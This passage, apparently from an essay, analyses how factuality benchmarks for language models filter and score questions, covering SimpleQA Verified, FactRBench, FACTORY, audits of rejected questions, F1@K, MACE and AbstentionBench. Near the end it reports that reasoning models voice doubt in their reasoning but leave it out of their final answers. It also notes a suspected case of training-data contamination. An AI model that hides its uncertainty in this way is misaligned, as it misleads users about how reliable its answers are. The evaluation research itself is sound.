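| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Before checking for conflicts | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Remove ambiguous or disputed questions without numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1% |
| Remove numeric questions whose sources differ by more than 5% | 1,073 | 56.5% |
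| Add acceptable ranges to numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove questions that all the leading models answered correctly | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The two checks for conflicts removed 145 questions, or 12%. OpenAI had estimated an error rate of about 3% for SimpleQA, or about 130 of its 4,326 questions. Haas and colleagues removed more than that, even if all 130 had survived the earlier cuts, which is very unlikely. They must have found faults that OpenAI's check missed, applied a stricter standard, or both. For example, two reputable sources may disagree about a date even though most people who look it up will find the same one.

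Gemini's F-scores suggest that it answered about 36% of the 145 removed questions correctly. It attempted nearly every question, so its F-score is close to its share of correct answers. That share implies about 658 correct answers before the two checks and 606 after them, a difference of 52. Gemini therefore failed about 1.5 times as often on the removed questions as on the ones that stayed. The true ratio may be lower, because Haas and colleagues also corrected some reference answers at this stage, which would have raised the score without any removals.

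Accepting a range of numerical answers raised the score by almost as much as removing the 145 questions did. SimpleQA's original grader required numbers to match the reference answer to its last significant figure. For the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, it rejected 8,333 because the reference answer was 8,282. Haas and colleagues now accept anything within about 1% for medium-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones, but still require an exact match for small counts. These ranges can be too wide. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the grader now accepts answers that are off by 100,000.

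The last step made the benchmark harder again by removing 73 easy questions. This selects for difficulty much less strongly than keeping only the failures. If 1% of the 1,073 questions were still faulty and none of the faulty ones were removed, the faulty share would rise to only about 1.07%.

On average, the models that Haas and colleagues tested scored almost the same on SimpleQA Verified as on SimpleQA, because removing faulty questions made the benchmark easier and selecting difficult ones made it harder. But GPT-4o, one of the three models used to choose difficult questions, lost 3.5 points, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors to another of the three, lost 4.0 and 4.4 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.5 points, even though the third model was also a Gemini. Despite this exception, selecting difficult questions is likely to put the models used to choose them at a disadvantage.

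Scores have risen a lot since then. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page lists a score of 74% for that model, released in February 2026, and a best score so far of 94%. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the F-scores above, because Epoch AI reports the percentage of questions answered correctly and now tells models to guess. It also suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct had seen the questions in training.

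The remaining faulty questions matter more as scores approach 100%. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 questions are faulty and that every model fails them. They would account for under 5% of the questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to answer correctly in 2025, but a third of the 60 that a model scoring 94% fails. At that level, a difference of one or two points between models may reflect how they interpret faulty questions more than what they know.

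### Incomplete reference fact sets

A question can also cause trouble for factual recall if its reference fact set leaves out much of what a good answer could contain. The filtered prompts in FactRBench, the benchmark that accompanies VERIFACT, have reference facts from four language models if they came from FactBench and from human answers if they came from Reddit. Liu and colleagues report these recall scores:

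| Model | Supplied reference facts? | Recall, facts from models | Recall, facts from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 77.13% | 16.54% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 68.40% | 13.75% |
| Mistral-123B | No | 67.28% | 16.57% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | 64.12% | 16.29% |

GPT-4o's 77% is hard to interpret because GPT-4o was one of the four models that supplied the facts. Liu and colleagues mark its score as possibly inflated. GPT-4o and Mistral-123B, which supplied no facts, have practically the same recall against human answers, but GPT-4o leads by about ten points against the facts from models. This suggests that its score is inflated by about that much.

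A rough calculation gives a similar result. The four models supplied about 286 facts per prompt, of which about 72, or 25%, came from GPT-4o. If nobody merged duplicates and GPT-4o's tested response was the same one that supplied its facts, that response would automatically cover this 25%. To reach 77% overall, it would need to cover only about 69% of the other three models' facts, close to Mistral's 67%. So GPT-4o's contribution to the list could explain most of its lead over Mistral, but only a small part of the 60-point drop between the two kinds of prompt.

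Recall can be underestimated, as Liu and colleagues warn, when a response contains facts missing from the list, but it can also be overestimated. Suppose that 100 facts are relevant to a prompt, and that the list drawn from the four models' responses contains only 60 of them. Another model covers 42 of those 60 and 3 of the other 40. Its measured recall is 70%, but its recall against all 100 facts is 45%. Language models probably have many of the same gaps in knowledge, so such a list is more likely to overstate another model's recall than to understate it.

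Conversely, the human answers may include facts that a good answer doesn't need. All twelve models that Liu and colleagues tested had recall between 12% and 18% on the Reddit prompts. Mistral-24B, at 17.46%, did slightly better than GPT-4o and Mistral-123B. Either every model leaves out more than four-fifths of what matters, or the lists contain many anecdotes, side issues and details that one Reddit user happened to mention. In the second case, some of these questions are in effect divergent, even though they ask for facts, because two good answers could have few facts in common.

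Each Reddit prompt has at least two highly rated answers, so a builder could check the lists by scoring one person's answer against the facts from another's. If people also scored about 15%, the models' low scores would mostly reflect the lists, but if people scored 60%, the models really would be leaving out a lot. Liu and colleagues don't report this comparison.

### Questions that go out of date

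Liu and colleagues illustrated recall with a question about why English is not the official language of the United States, but the question's premise was already false when their paper came out. Two months earlier, on March 1, 2025, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14224, *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States* (Federal Register, 2025), which states that "English is the official language of the United States" (White House, 2025).

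The main claim in Llama 3.1 70B's response, that there is no official federal language, is now out of date too. A model that corrected the premise and mentioned the executive order would be right but could have a recall of zero, because the reference facts are reasons for a situation that no longer exists.

Its precision could also fall. Liu and colleagues saved the web pages they used as evidence so that researchers could check every model against the same material. This makes scores reproducible, but pages saved before the order would contradict a correct answer. A live search would find the order, but the same response could then get different scores in different years.

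A filter would have had trouble spotting the question about English in advance, because its answer had been stable for over two centuries and no word in it signals that the answer could change. In contrast, the word "latest" marks Chen and colleagues' example of a time-sensitive question, a FactBench prompt asking for the latest 50 versions of the Linux kernel. The question about English could easily be reworded as "Why did the United States have no official language at the federal level before 2025?", which has the same reference facts and won't go out of date.

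Builders can only make such repairs if they recheck their questions. Bayat and colleagues plan to update FactBench every year by generating new responses to the existing prompts, adding new prompts, and ranking all the prompts by hallucination score. An outdated prompt could rank high because models that know what has changed would make claims that older web pages contradict. Each update could therefore favor outdated prompts unless someone also rereads the highest-ranked ones.

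## Answerable questions that the filter removes

The made-up filter in the previous section removed 270 of 300 divergent questions, but also 70 of the 700 questions that a benchmark could have scored. Suppose that 200 of those 700 are hard and 500 are easy, and that a model gets 40% of the hard ones and 80% of the easy ones right. Its score on all 700 is (80 + 400)/700, or 68.6%. If the 70 removed questions are a random mix, its score on the other 630 will be about the same. But if all 70 are hard, the model gets 52 of the remaining 130 hard questions right, and its score rises to (52 + 400)/630, or 71.7%.

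The loss can also separate two models that are equally good overall:

| | Hard questions right | Easy questions right | Score on all 700 | Score on the 630 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40% | 80% | 68.6% | 71.7% |
| Second model | 60% | 72% | 68.6% | 69.5% |

In general, let $w$ be the share of answerable questions that the filter removes, $a_k$ a model's accuracy on the answerable questions it keeps, and $a_r$ the model's accuracy on those it removes. The filter then inflates the score by

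$$w\,(a_k - a_r)$$

For the first model this is 0.1 × (71.7 − 40), or about 3 points. The formula gives zero if the lost questions are no harder than the rest, so a benchmark builder needs to know which answerable questions the filter removed as well as how many.

Builders rarely find out that a filter has removed an answerable question, because most don't publish their rejects. Other researchers can notice a wrongly kept question in the published benchmark, as FACTORY's builders noticed the opinion-seeking prompts in FactBench. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a benchmark that has models choose between two options at a decision point in a long task, discloses more than most. It gives the number of questions left after each stage (4,657, 1,809, 729 and 502) and prints two that an earlier run removed, though two examples can't show how often the filters were wrong.

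### Rules that are too broad

Liu and colleagues' filter for VERIFACT classifies a request for an example of a police-misconduct lawsuit as divergent, which makes sense for measuring recall. But their benchmark also measures factual precision, and the request would be a good test of whether models invent court cases. Liu and colleagues could have kept such prompts for measuring precision only.

The filter's rule against inputs that aren't questions removes "Voltage doesn't kill, Amperage kills", one of the examples in the instructions, even though a physicist could say how true it is. The rule would also remove all of FActScore's requests for biographies. It would discard a request to explain the UK's Protection from Eviction Act 1977, which Chen and colleagues print as a sample of FACTORY's prompts, because it begins with "Explain". It helps to check what a benchmark was measuring before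 borrowing its filter.

### Models that can't find the answer

FACTORY has a different weakness. Before any person saw a prompt, language models tried to answer it using passages from MassiveDS, a large collection of text that includes Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and web pages. Chen and colleagues dropped the prompts that the models found unanswerable. They had good reason to filter prompts, since an older benchmark, LongFact, includes the question "Who is Emilia Chico?", and she isn't well known enough for anyone to answer it.

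A model can judge an answerable question unanswerable because the collection lacks the answer, because the search misses it, or because the model doesn't recognize it. Suppose each of these failures has a 5% chance of occurring for a question about a well-known subject and a 20% chance for one about an obscure subject. The filter would then keep about 86% of answerable questions about well-known subjects but only 51% of those about obscure ones. It would lose many of the rare facts that FACTORY is supposed to test.

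The actual loss of answerable questions may be much smaller, because models wrote the questions from retrieved passages and the answer was often in or near the passage. Chen and colleagues don't report how many prompts this step removed. Their human annotators used a looser standard, counting a prompt as answerable if the answer was on any trustworthy public page, but they never saw the prompts that the models had rejected.

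A filter can remove an answerable question because the search tool can't reach the website it depends on. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes excluding such questions from training data, either because the search provider hadn't indexed the website or because a CAPTCHA blocked automated visitors. A model learns little from a question it has no way to answer. In a benchmark, though, the same rule would make the selection of questions depend on the builder's choice of search provider. FACTS Parametric's requirement that Wikipedia support every answer has a similar effect, though everyone can see what the source is.

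Some builders also treat repeated failure as a sign of a bad question. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026), another paper on training data, describes removing every problem that a fairly strong model failed five times out of five, on the grounds that such problems are too difficult or ambiguous. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a sound problem on each independent try, the chance of losing that problem is

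$$(1-p)^5$$

This is 3% when $p$ is 0.5, 33% when $p$ is 0.2, and 77% when $p$ is 0.05. The rule treats ambiguous problems the same as problems that are merely too hard for the model, and the latter are the most important ones to keep in a hard benchmark.

*ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images as well as text, handled the same signal better. Its builders tried 2,200 generated questions on four models, and all four failed 147 of them. The builders reasoned that these might be difficult, ambiguous or invalid, so they had people review them, along with another 866 that only one or two models had answered correctly.

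### Looking again at "unanswerable" questions

Several older studies tested how reliable "no answer" labels are. The largest, *MKQA* (Longpre, Lu and Daiber, 2020), re-annotated 10,000 queries from Natural Questions. The original annotators had looked for answers on one Wikipedia page per query, whereas *MKQA* had five new annotators search the whole web for each query. If at least two of the new annotators gave the same answer, it became a reference answer. If no two agreed, an expert reviewed all five attempts and decided.

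The share of queries without a short answer fell from 63% to 32.4%. More than half of the queries still without a short answer had a long one, but Longpre and colleagues count these as unanswerable for simplicity. Only about 14% of the queries had no clear answer of any length.

They give three examples of what had gone wrong:

- **The answer was on another page.** The biggest winner on *Wheel of Fortune* was Autumn Erhard, according to the show's own Wikipedia article. The original annotators had a page about game show records.
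- **The answer wasn't on Wikipedia.** Other websites say that a saltwater crocodile has 66 teeth.
- **The annotators missed it.** The page on the languages of Ukraine plainly gives Ukrainian as the answer to which language people speak there.

Longpre and colleagues think the third cause was the most common, because one of the new answers appears in 70.4% of the pages that supposedly had none. That figure is probably too high, since a number or a country's name can appear on a page without answering the question. Asai and Choi checked by hand and found a missed answer in only 8% of cases, but they chose questions on which every annotator had reported no answer, which would make missed answers rarer.

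Still, both studies support the main point, since 59% of the questions in Asai and Choi's sample were sound. Asai and Choi found answers to about three-quarters of the simple factual ones outside Wikipedia. They also examined 350 questions in Bengali, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Telugu. Between 2% and 14% of these were ill-defined, depending on the language, compared with 38% in English. Discarding every "unanswerable" question would therefore remove an even larger share of good ones in those languages.

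The recovered questions also seem to be harder than average. Longpre and colleagues scored one model against both sets of labels, giving it credit for correctly declining to answer. Its best F1 score fell from 69.4% with the old labels to 52.1% with the new ones, mainly because more questions now required an answer. The comparison exaggerates the difficulty somewhat, because the model still had to answer from the original pages, some of which don't contain the new answers.

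Annotators can even reject questions that already have answers. *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021) reports that new annotators marked 9% of the yes/no questions from one dataset and 13% from another as unanswerable, although every one had an answer in the original datasets. One question asked whether US Nintendo 64 games work in Australia. The passage supplied with it discussed the games but didn't mention Australia, though anyone with an Australian console could find the answer by trying a US game on it.

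### Disagreement that isn't ambiguity

Two people may give different answers because the question is ambiguous or because one of them made a mistake, and a filter based on agreement can't tell which. In its last filter, *The Tasteful Agent* keeps a question only if four language-model judges all choose the labeled answer, and it calls the rest undecidable. Suppose every question had a clear answer, and each judge independently got easy questions right 98% of the time and hard ones 90% of the time. The filter would still remove 8% of the easy questions and 34% of the hard ones.

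For *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) cleaned up datasets for testing fact verifiers, which are models that judge whether a document supports a statement. Two annotators examined each of 344 suspicious examples for wrong labels and debatable points, and agreed on only 52.4%. The team then rechecked the disagreements for mistakes. According to an appendix, they revised 65 annotations out of 106 cases, which would mean that about six in ten of those disagreements involved a mistake. In the main text, 106 and 65 are instead the sizes of two groups that they rechecked, so the exact share is unclear. Still, they revised enough labels to show that a first-round disagreement is weak evidence of ambiguity.

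### Preferring a clean set

Some benchmark builders deliberately accept this loss. At an earlier stage, Seo and colleagues had a language model label each statement as verifiable, ambiguous or unverifiable, and kept only those labeled verifiable. This removed about 42% of the examples, including "This is not considered overpopulation", which uses "this" without specifying what it refers to. The model was given only the statement, so it would also have rejected statements whose meaning was clear from the accompanying document.

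Seo and colleagues say they wanted the filter to have high precision, meaning that nearly everything it kept should be verifiable, rather than high recall, which would mean keeping nearly everything verifiable. This was a reasonable choice for a team that needed fewer than 2,000 examples and had 14 datasets to draw on. They warn readers not to treat the 42% as the share of statements that nobody could verify. Even with this strict filter, they later found 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%) and 117 with wrong labels (6.7%) among the 1,749 that remained.

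### Questions that become answerable

A rejection can also be right at the time and wrong later. Until November 2026, nobody knew whether the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was true, so a careful builder would have removed the question or made "nobody knows" the reference answer. Then the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a language for computer-checked proofs and its library, verified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The question now suits a short-answer benchmark, with "yes" as the answer, but a filter that relies on a model trained before the proof would still remove it.

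*UQ* (2025) collects 500 questions that had no known answer when they were chosen. Rules, language models and human reviewers selected them from a pool of about 3 million. A factuality benchmark would have needed to reject all 500 at that time, but each one becomes a candidate once somebody solves it. Benchmark builders who record when and why they rejected a question can reconsider it later.

### What the remaining questions represent

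People use chatbots for much more than looking up facts. About one in five consumer messages to ChatGPT seeks information, according to OpenAI figures reported in *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026). *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the same data that 28.1% of requests are for practical advice, 21% for writing and 4.6% for coding help. An earlier OpenAI study sorted messages by purpose instead and found that 49% asked for information or advice and 40% asked the chatbot to produce something, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

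A filter for open-ended questions can do the most damage in the advice category, which includes requests for instructions and help with schoolwork. Many of these requests have settled answers. If all information-seeking messages and half of the requests for practical advice are answerable, answerable messages make up about 34% of the total. A filter that removed all requests for advice would then lose 14 of those 34 percentage points, or about 41% of the answerable messages.

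Health was the largest subject in the 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyzed, at one conversation in ten. A panel of US adults shared the conversations between July 2025 and June 2026. The panelists volunteered, so they may not be typical users. The WILDSEEK guidelines would class a question about whether to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets as analytical, because the person asking wants personal advice. But medical references cover the interaction, and a false answer could hurt somebody. A benchmark without such questions may still measure how accurately a model answers questions about awards and municipalities, but its score is a poor estimate of how often the model misleads its users.

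### Does a small clean set rank models better?

A benchmark builder might argue that losing answerable questions matters little for ranking models, because a few hundred good questions rank them better than thousands of doubtful ones. SimpleQA Verified, which has less than a quarter as many questions as SimpleQA, relies on similar reasoning.

Seo and colleagues' results partly support the reply. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck, a small specialized verifier, dropped from second to fifth among nine models, while OpenAI's much larger o1 rose from third to second. On the ambiguous examples alone, o1 scored lower than the small model Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that those examples were adding noise.

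But the procedure may have favored models like o1. Seo and colleagues checked a label for errors only where at least one of four general-purpose language models gave a different one, so every correction moved a label toward such a model's output. They left those four models out of the ranking, but two of them, like o1, were made by OpenAI. The comparison also doesn't show whether the 42% they had discarded earlier would have changed the ranking.

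A calculation shows when the reply holds. Suppose that model A would get 72% of all answerable questions right and model B 68%, and that their errors are independent. With $n$ questions and scores $p_A$ and $p_B$, the sampling error of the gap between them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

| Benchmark | Expected gap | Sampling error | Chance that A ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answerable questions, fairly chosen | 4.0 points | 3.7 points | 86% |
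| 1,000 questions, 200 of them unsuitable, on which both models score 30% | 3.2 points | 2.2 points | 93% |
| The same 1,000, but B scores 45% on the unsuitable ones | 0.2 points | 2.2 points | 54% |
| 300 answerable questions, after the filter has lost half of the hard ones | 1.3 points | 3.6 points | 64% |

(In the last row, 2 in 7 answerable questions are hard, as in the first example. A gets 60% of the hard ones and 76.8% of the easy ones right, and B gets 40% and 79.2%.)

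The large noisy set ranks the two models more reliably than the small clean one as long as the unsuitable questions affect both models equally. If those questions favor B, the large set's ranking is close to chance, and the reply is right. But the clean set is also much less reliable if it has lost the questions on which A is better. Collecting more questions through the same filter wouldn't fix this, because it would reduce the sampling error but not the bias.

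### Auditing the rejects

Builders can measure both errors with a fairly small audit:

1. Save every rejected question, with the date, the stage that removed it and the reason.
2. Draw a random sample of 100 rejected questions and another of 100 kept ones, and mix them so that the people labeling them can't tell which is which.
3. Have two people separately search for an answer to each question and decide whether the benchmark's score could mark it. A third person checks their disagreements for mistakes before calling anything ambiguous.
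4. Calculate both error rates.
5. Run several models on the wrongly removed questions and compare their scores with those on the answerable questions that the filter kept.

The filter in the first example rejected 340 questions and kept 660. An audit of 100 questions from each group would find about 21 answerable questions among the rejected ones and about 5 unsuitable questions among the kept ones. At those rates, the filter wrongly removed about 71 questions (0.21 × 340) and correctly kept about 627 (0.95 × 660). It therefore removed about 10% of the roughly 698 answerable questions, though with samples of this size the true figure could be anywhere from about 7% to 14%.

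The 10% is important to report alongside the 21% because the two measure different things. The 21% is the share of rejections that were wrong, and such a share can look harmless even when there are many rejections. For example, the labeling step in FactBench rejected about 82,000 prompts. If only one in ten of those rejections was wrong, the step removed 8,200 usable prompts, eight times as many as the finished benchmark contains.

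The last step of the audit works even with few questions. A model's accuracy on 21 wrongly removed questions has a sampling error of about 11 points. The formula for the inflated score multiplies that accuracy by $w$, about 0.1 here, so this error adds only about one point of uncertainty to the estimate. The labelers will already have found most of the reference answers in step 3.

*CaTS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark on describing data that change over time, is a precedent for this comparison, although its filter selected for difficulty. Its builders kept the questions that one model had answered incorrectly, then tested five other models on those and on 600 questions that the first model had answered correctly. All five scored 5 to 29 points higher on the second group. The builders released all 38,400 questions as well as the 7,000 hard ones, so other researchers can repeat the comparison.

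Labeling 200 questions twice would take about 33 hours at five minutes per question, the time FACTORY's annotators took. Labeling only the cases that look suspicious would take less time. Seo and colleagues did this, using language models to narrow 1,749 examples down to 344. This method is good for finding errors but can't give an error rate, because it misses any case where the models' output matches a wrong decision.

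If the audit shows that hard questions are missing, the builder can restore the ones it found and loosen the rule that removed them. The builder can instead give the remaining hard questions more weight. In the first example, counting the 130 hard questions as 200 brings the model's score back to 68.6%. Weighting works only if the missing hard questions resemble the remaining ones, which is doubtful when the filter removed them because no model could find the answer.

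## Scoring open-ended questions instead of removing them

An audit can recover questions that a filter removed by mistake, but not those that can't be graded with the benchmark's current scoring method, such as the one about the ten best restaurants in Tokyo. To keep those, a builder can change how answers are scored. There are several ways to do this, though some measure something other than truth.

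### Checking only the verifiable claims

SAFE and VeriScore both measure factual precision with web searches, so neither needs a reference answer. They differ mainly in how they treat opinions.

SAFE first extracts every claim. A language model then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "he" with a name, and discards any it classifies as irrelevant to the prompt. Checking relevance is a poor way to filter out opinions, because "this is one of the best restaurants in Tokyo" is highly relevant to the Tokyo question. When Song and colleagues ran these steps on five texts, SAFE discarded 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the discarded claims were in fact relevant.

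VeriScore has no relevance test. Its extractor processes one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before it and one after as context, and lists only the claims that can be checked against evidence. Song and colleagues asked three raters whether VeriScore's or SAFE's list of claims had more verifiable and less unverifiable content. The raters chose SAFE's list only 26 times out of 360. The comparison may be slightly unfair to SAFE because it left out SAFE's relevance test to save time and money.

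Checking the claims is harder than extracting them. SAFE's ratings matched crowdworkers' on 72% of claims and were right in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements, according to *MAD-Fact* (2025). But Song and colleagues point out that SAFE's developers tested it only on biographies. SAFE also relies on Google's short search snippets. In an example from *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), SAFE marked the claim that Antonio Gasalla appeared in numerous plays as unsupported because the snippets didn't make it clear, even though several paragraphs of his Wikipedia article support it.

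VeriScore uses snippets too, and it counts inconclusive claims as unsupported, whereas FactBench counts each as half an error. Reading whole pages might not help much. Song and colleagues opened the pages behind the snippets for 15 inconclusive claims and could confirm one. Two others were too vague to check, and further searching on the remaining 12 found only weak evidence against one.

These methods keep prompts that mix facts with opinion or advice, such as requests for travel itineraries, but score only the factual part.

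### Replacing the list of facts with a number

To score coverage without a reference fact set, SAFE's developers used F1@K, which VeriScore also uses. The builder chooses a number $K$ of true claims that a full response should contain, without saying which claims they are. If a response has a factual precision of $P$ and evidence supports $S$ of its claims, then

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

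and the score is 0 if $S$ is 0.

Song and colleagues set $K$ separately for each kind of prompt, at the median number of claims in the tested models' responses. $K$ was 11 for prompts that ChatGPT users had shared and 26 for biographies. If a response makes 20 claims and 15 are supported, its precision is 0.75 whatever the value of $K$. With a $K$ of 11, its recall is 1 and its F1@K is 0.86, but with a $K$ of 26, its recall is 15/26 and its F1@K falls to 0.65.

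Long responses have an advantage under this score. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 wrote about 16 sentences per response and averaged 56.0 out of 100. The November version wrote about 9 and averaged 43.5. Song and colleagues attribute the lower score to the shorter responses.

Liu and colleagues object that one fixed $K$ can't suit every prompt, because it can overstate coverage on simple questions and understate it on complex ones. For example, a response to a simple question might reach $K$ through true side remarks. A fixed $K$ can also understate coverage on simple questions. If a question needs only five facts and $K$ is 21, a response that gives exactly those five has a recall of 24%. Setting $K$ by the kind of prompt reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because prompts of the same kind still differ in how many facts they need.

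*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls $K$ a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports the number of supported claims instead. It also objects that recall can exceed 1, but the formula above, which *FactCorrector* (2026) also gives, prevents this. The first objection is stronger because adding a few long-winded models to a comparison raises the median, which can lower every other model's score. The definition of $K$ also varies. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, not of all claims, which makes full recall easier to reach.

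The F1@K score for the Tokyo question isn't very meaningful. The list of ten mediocre noodle shops, with 30 true claims, would still get a perfect 1.00 with VeriScore's extraction and a $K$ of 11, while a reply asking about the user's budget would get 0.

### Accepting any of several right answers

Some questions have more than one right answer but few enough to list. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) built MACE, a benchmark of 12,000 questions about awards, political offices, regions, numbers, rivers and languages. Each subject has 500 questions with one right answer, 500 with two, 500 with four and 500 with six.

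The questions follow templates, such as "Name one person who received {award} between {lower_year} and {upper_year}." Widening the range of years adds correct answers but keeps the rest of the wording the same, so differences in a model's results are more likely to come from the number of answers.

The numbers came from rules, and the other facts came from Wikidata, a public database with many gaps. To get complete lists of right answers, Wang and colleagues kept only subjects whose records looked complete. An award, for example, had to have exactly one winner a year and no missing years. Annotators then checked the remaining entries and agreed with a kappa of 0.94. Wang and colleagues kept 175 of the 8,422 awards they had retrieved.

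MACE was used to test ways of estimating a model's confidence. One common method is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. Suppose a model is asked 20 times to name a headache drug, and it says ibuprofen 12 times, acetaminophen 6 times and something wrong twice. It is right 90% of the time, but the agreement method gives acetaminophen a confidence of only 6/20, or 30%.

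The results for Llama 3.1 70B show the same problem:

| Right answers per question | Accuracy | Confidence from agreement | Confidence the model stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% | 94.7% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% | 93.1% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% | 92.3% |

The larger model's confidence, measured by how often its answers agree, was 15.4 points lower on questions with six correct answers than on questions with one. The drop was 5.6 points for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Wang and colleagues think the larger model's confidence drops more because it knows more of the correct answers and alternates between them. A benchmark builder who removes questions on which a model keeps changing its answer would therefore lose many good questions that have several correct answers, and might lose more with a better model.

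Wang and colleagues' remedy is to add up the probabilities that the model assigned to its sampled responses. With all four kinds of question mixed together, this method gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 76.7% of the time, only slightly better than the agreement method's 75.3%.

A benchmark can keep divergent questions that have clear boundaries if it grades them against a list of right answers. "Foods high in protein" could become "Name one food with at least 20 grams of protein per 100 grams", and the grader could look up the answer in a nutrition database. But the benchmark's builder has then chosen the boundary for the user. Wang and colleagues excluded subjects where the right answer depends on opinion, and they give "Tell me a great scientist in 2025" as an example of a question whose answers nobody could list in full.

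### Sorting first, then scoring each type differently

*MinosEval* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses different methods for factoid and non-factoid questions. GPT-4o first sorts them, using each question and a reference answer. The definition of "factoid" is broad enough to include a request for the five tallest mountains and their average height, but a request for a résumé is non-factoid.

For a factoid question, a language model extracts key points from the reference answer. For each point, a smaller model then estimates the probability $e$ that a response supports the point and the probability $c$ that the response contradicts it. The response's score is the average of $e - c$ over the key points. A response that clearly supports three of four points and clearly contradicts the fourth scores about (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

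For a non-factoid question, a language model writes five sample answers of different quality, then ranks all the responses together using the samples as a guide. The output for either type of question is a ranking, so it shows which responses are better than others but not whether any are good.

GPT-4o sorted 82% to 89% of questions correctly without examples and 91% to 98% with five examples. Fan and colleagues compared the final rankings with human ones using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and around 0 for unrelated orders:

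| Dataset | Sorting accuracy with examples | MinosEval | MinosEval, sorted by people | Plain ranking by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignBench | 97.7% | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| GaokaoBench | 95.1% | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| ANTIQUE | 90.9% | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| TREC-DL-NF | 91.0% | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Sorting the questions helps a little on the first two datasets, but on the other two it helps only when people do the sorting. On ANTIQUE's non-factoid questions alone, MinosEval's correlation was 0.76, against 0.69 for plain ranking. If the overall figures are simple averages over questions, its correlation on ANTIQUE's factoid questions must have been only about 0.45. On ANTIQUE, then, the sample answers seem to have helped and the key points seem to have hurt.

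The human rankings for AlignBench and GaokaoBench were made partly with GPT-4o. Three people and GPT-4o ranked the responses separately, and the final order was set by consensus. The people changed GPT-4o's ranking in 98% of cases, but it may still have influenced them. GPT-4o also wrote some of the responses it ranked.

MinosEval can rank responses to creative prompts, which most factuality benchmarks remove. But it needs a reference answer for every question, including non-factoid ones. If a prompt asks for a joke, the reference is only one of many acceptable jokes.

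### Marking against a rubric

Experts can also write down in advance what a good response should do, without writing the response itself. Each item in such a rubric has a number of points, and serious mistakes have negative points. A grader then decides which items apply. For a question about taking ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, a rubric might look like this:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
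| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure or weaken some tablets | +5 |
| Advises the user to ask a pharmacist or doctor | +3 |
| Asks which tablets the user takes | +2 |
| States that ibuprofen is safe with all blood pressure tablets | −5 |

A response that gives the warning and the advice but doesn't ask about the tablets scores 8 out of 10. If it also states that ibuprofen is safe with all of them, it scores 3.

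Rubrics are well suited to requests for advice, which filters tend to remove even when experts largely agree on the answer. They can also give credit when the model asks a good question, which F1@K can't. But somebody has to write a new rubric for nearly every prompt, and assigning the points takes judgment. High agreement between graders wouldn't show that a rubric is right, because they could all apply the same bad item consistently. It therefore makes sense to have a second expert write rubrics for some of the prompts and check whether both sets rank the models in the same order.

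### Testing whether the model declines

A question with no answer can still test whether a model recognizes that there isn't one. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. Some have no known answer, a false premise, an outdated or subjective answer, or an unclear intention. Others leave out a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" Kirichenko and colleagues made more questions with missing details by deleting everything except the final question from math and science problems.

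A model passes an unanswerable question if it declines to answer, asks for clarification, expresses uncertainty or points out the problem with the question. The main score is the share of unanswerable questions it passes. A model that declined everything would score 100%, so the datasets also include answerable questions, and Kirichenko and colleagues check how many of a model's refusals were appropriate.

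The grader, Llama 3.1 8B, correctly graded 88% of a hand-labeled sample. If it made mistakes equally often in both directions, a model that declined 60% of the time would score about 58%, and a 10-point difference between two models would shrink to 7.6 points. This error is tolerable when the difference between models is large, but not when it is small.

Scores on AbstentionBench ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset of unknown answers to nearly zero on one of medical questions with missing details. Larger Llama models scored barely higher than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than the models they were based on. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable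 from unsolvable problems but often fail to say that a problem is unsolvable. The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. Even with these older models, an instruction describing when to decline improved the results.

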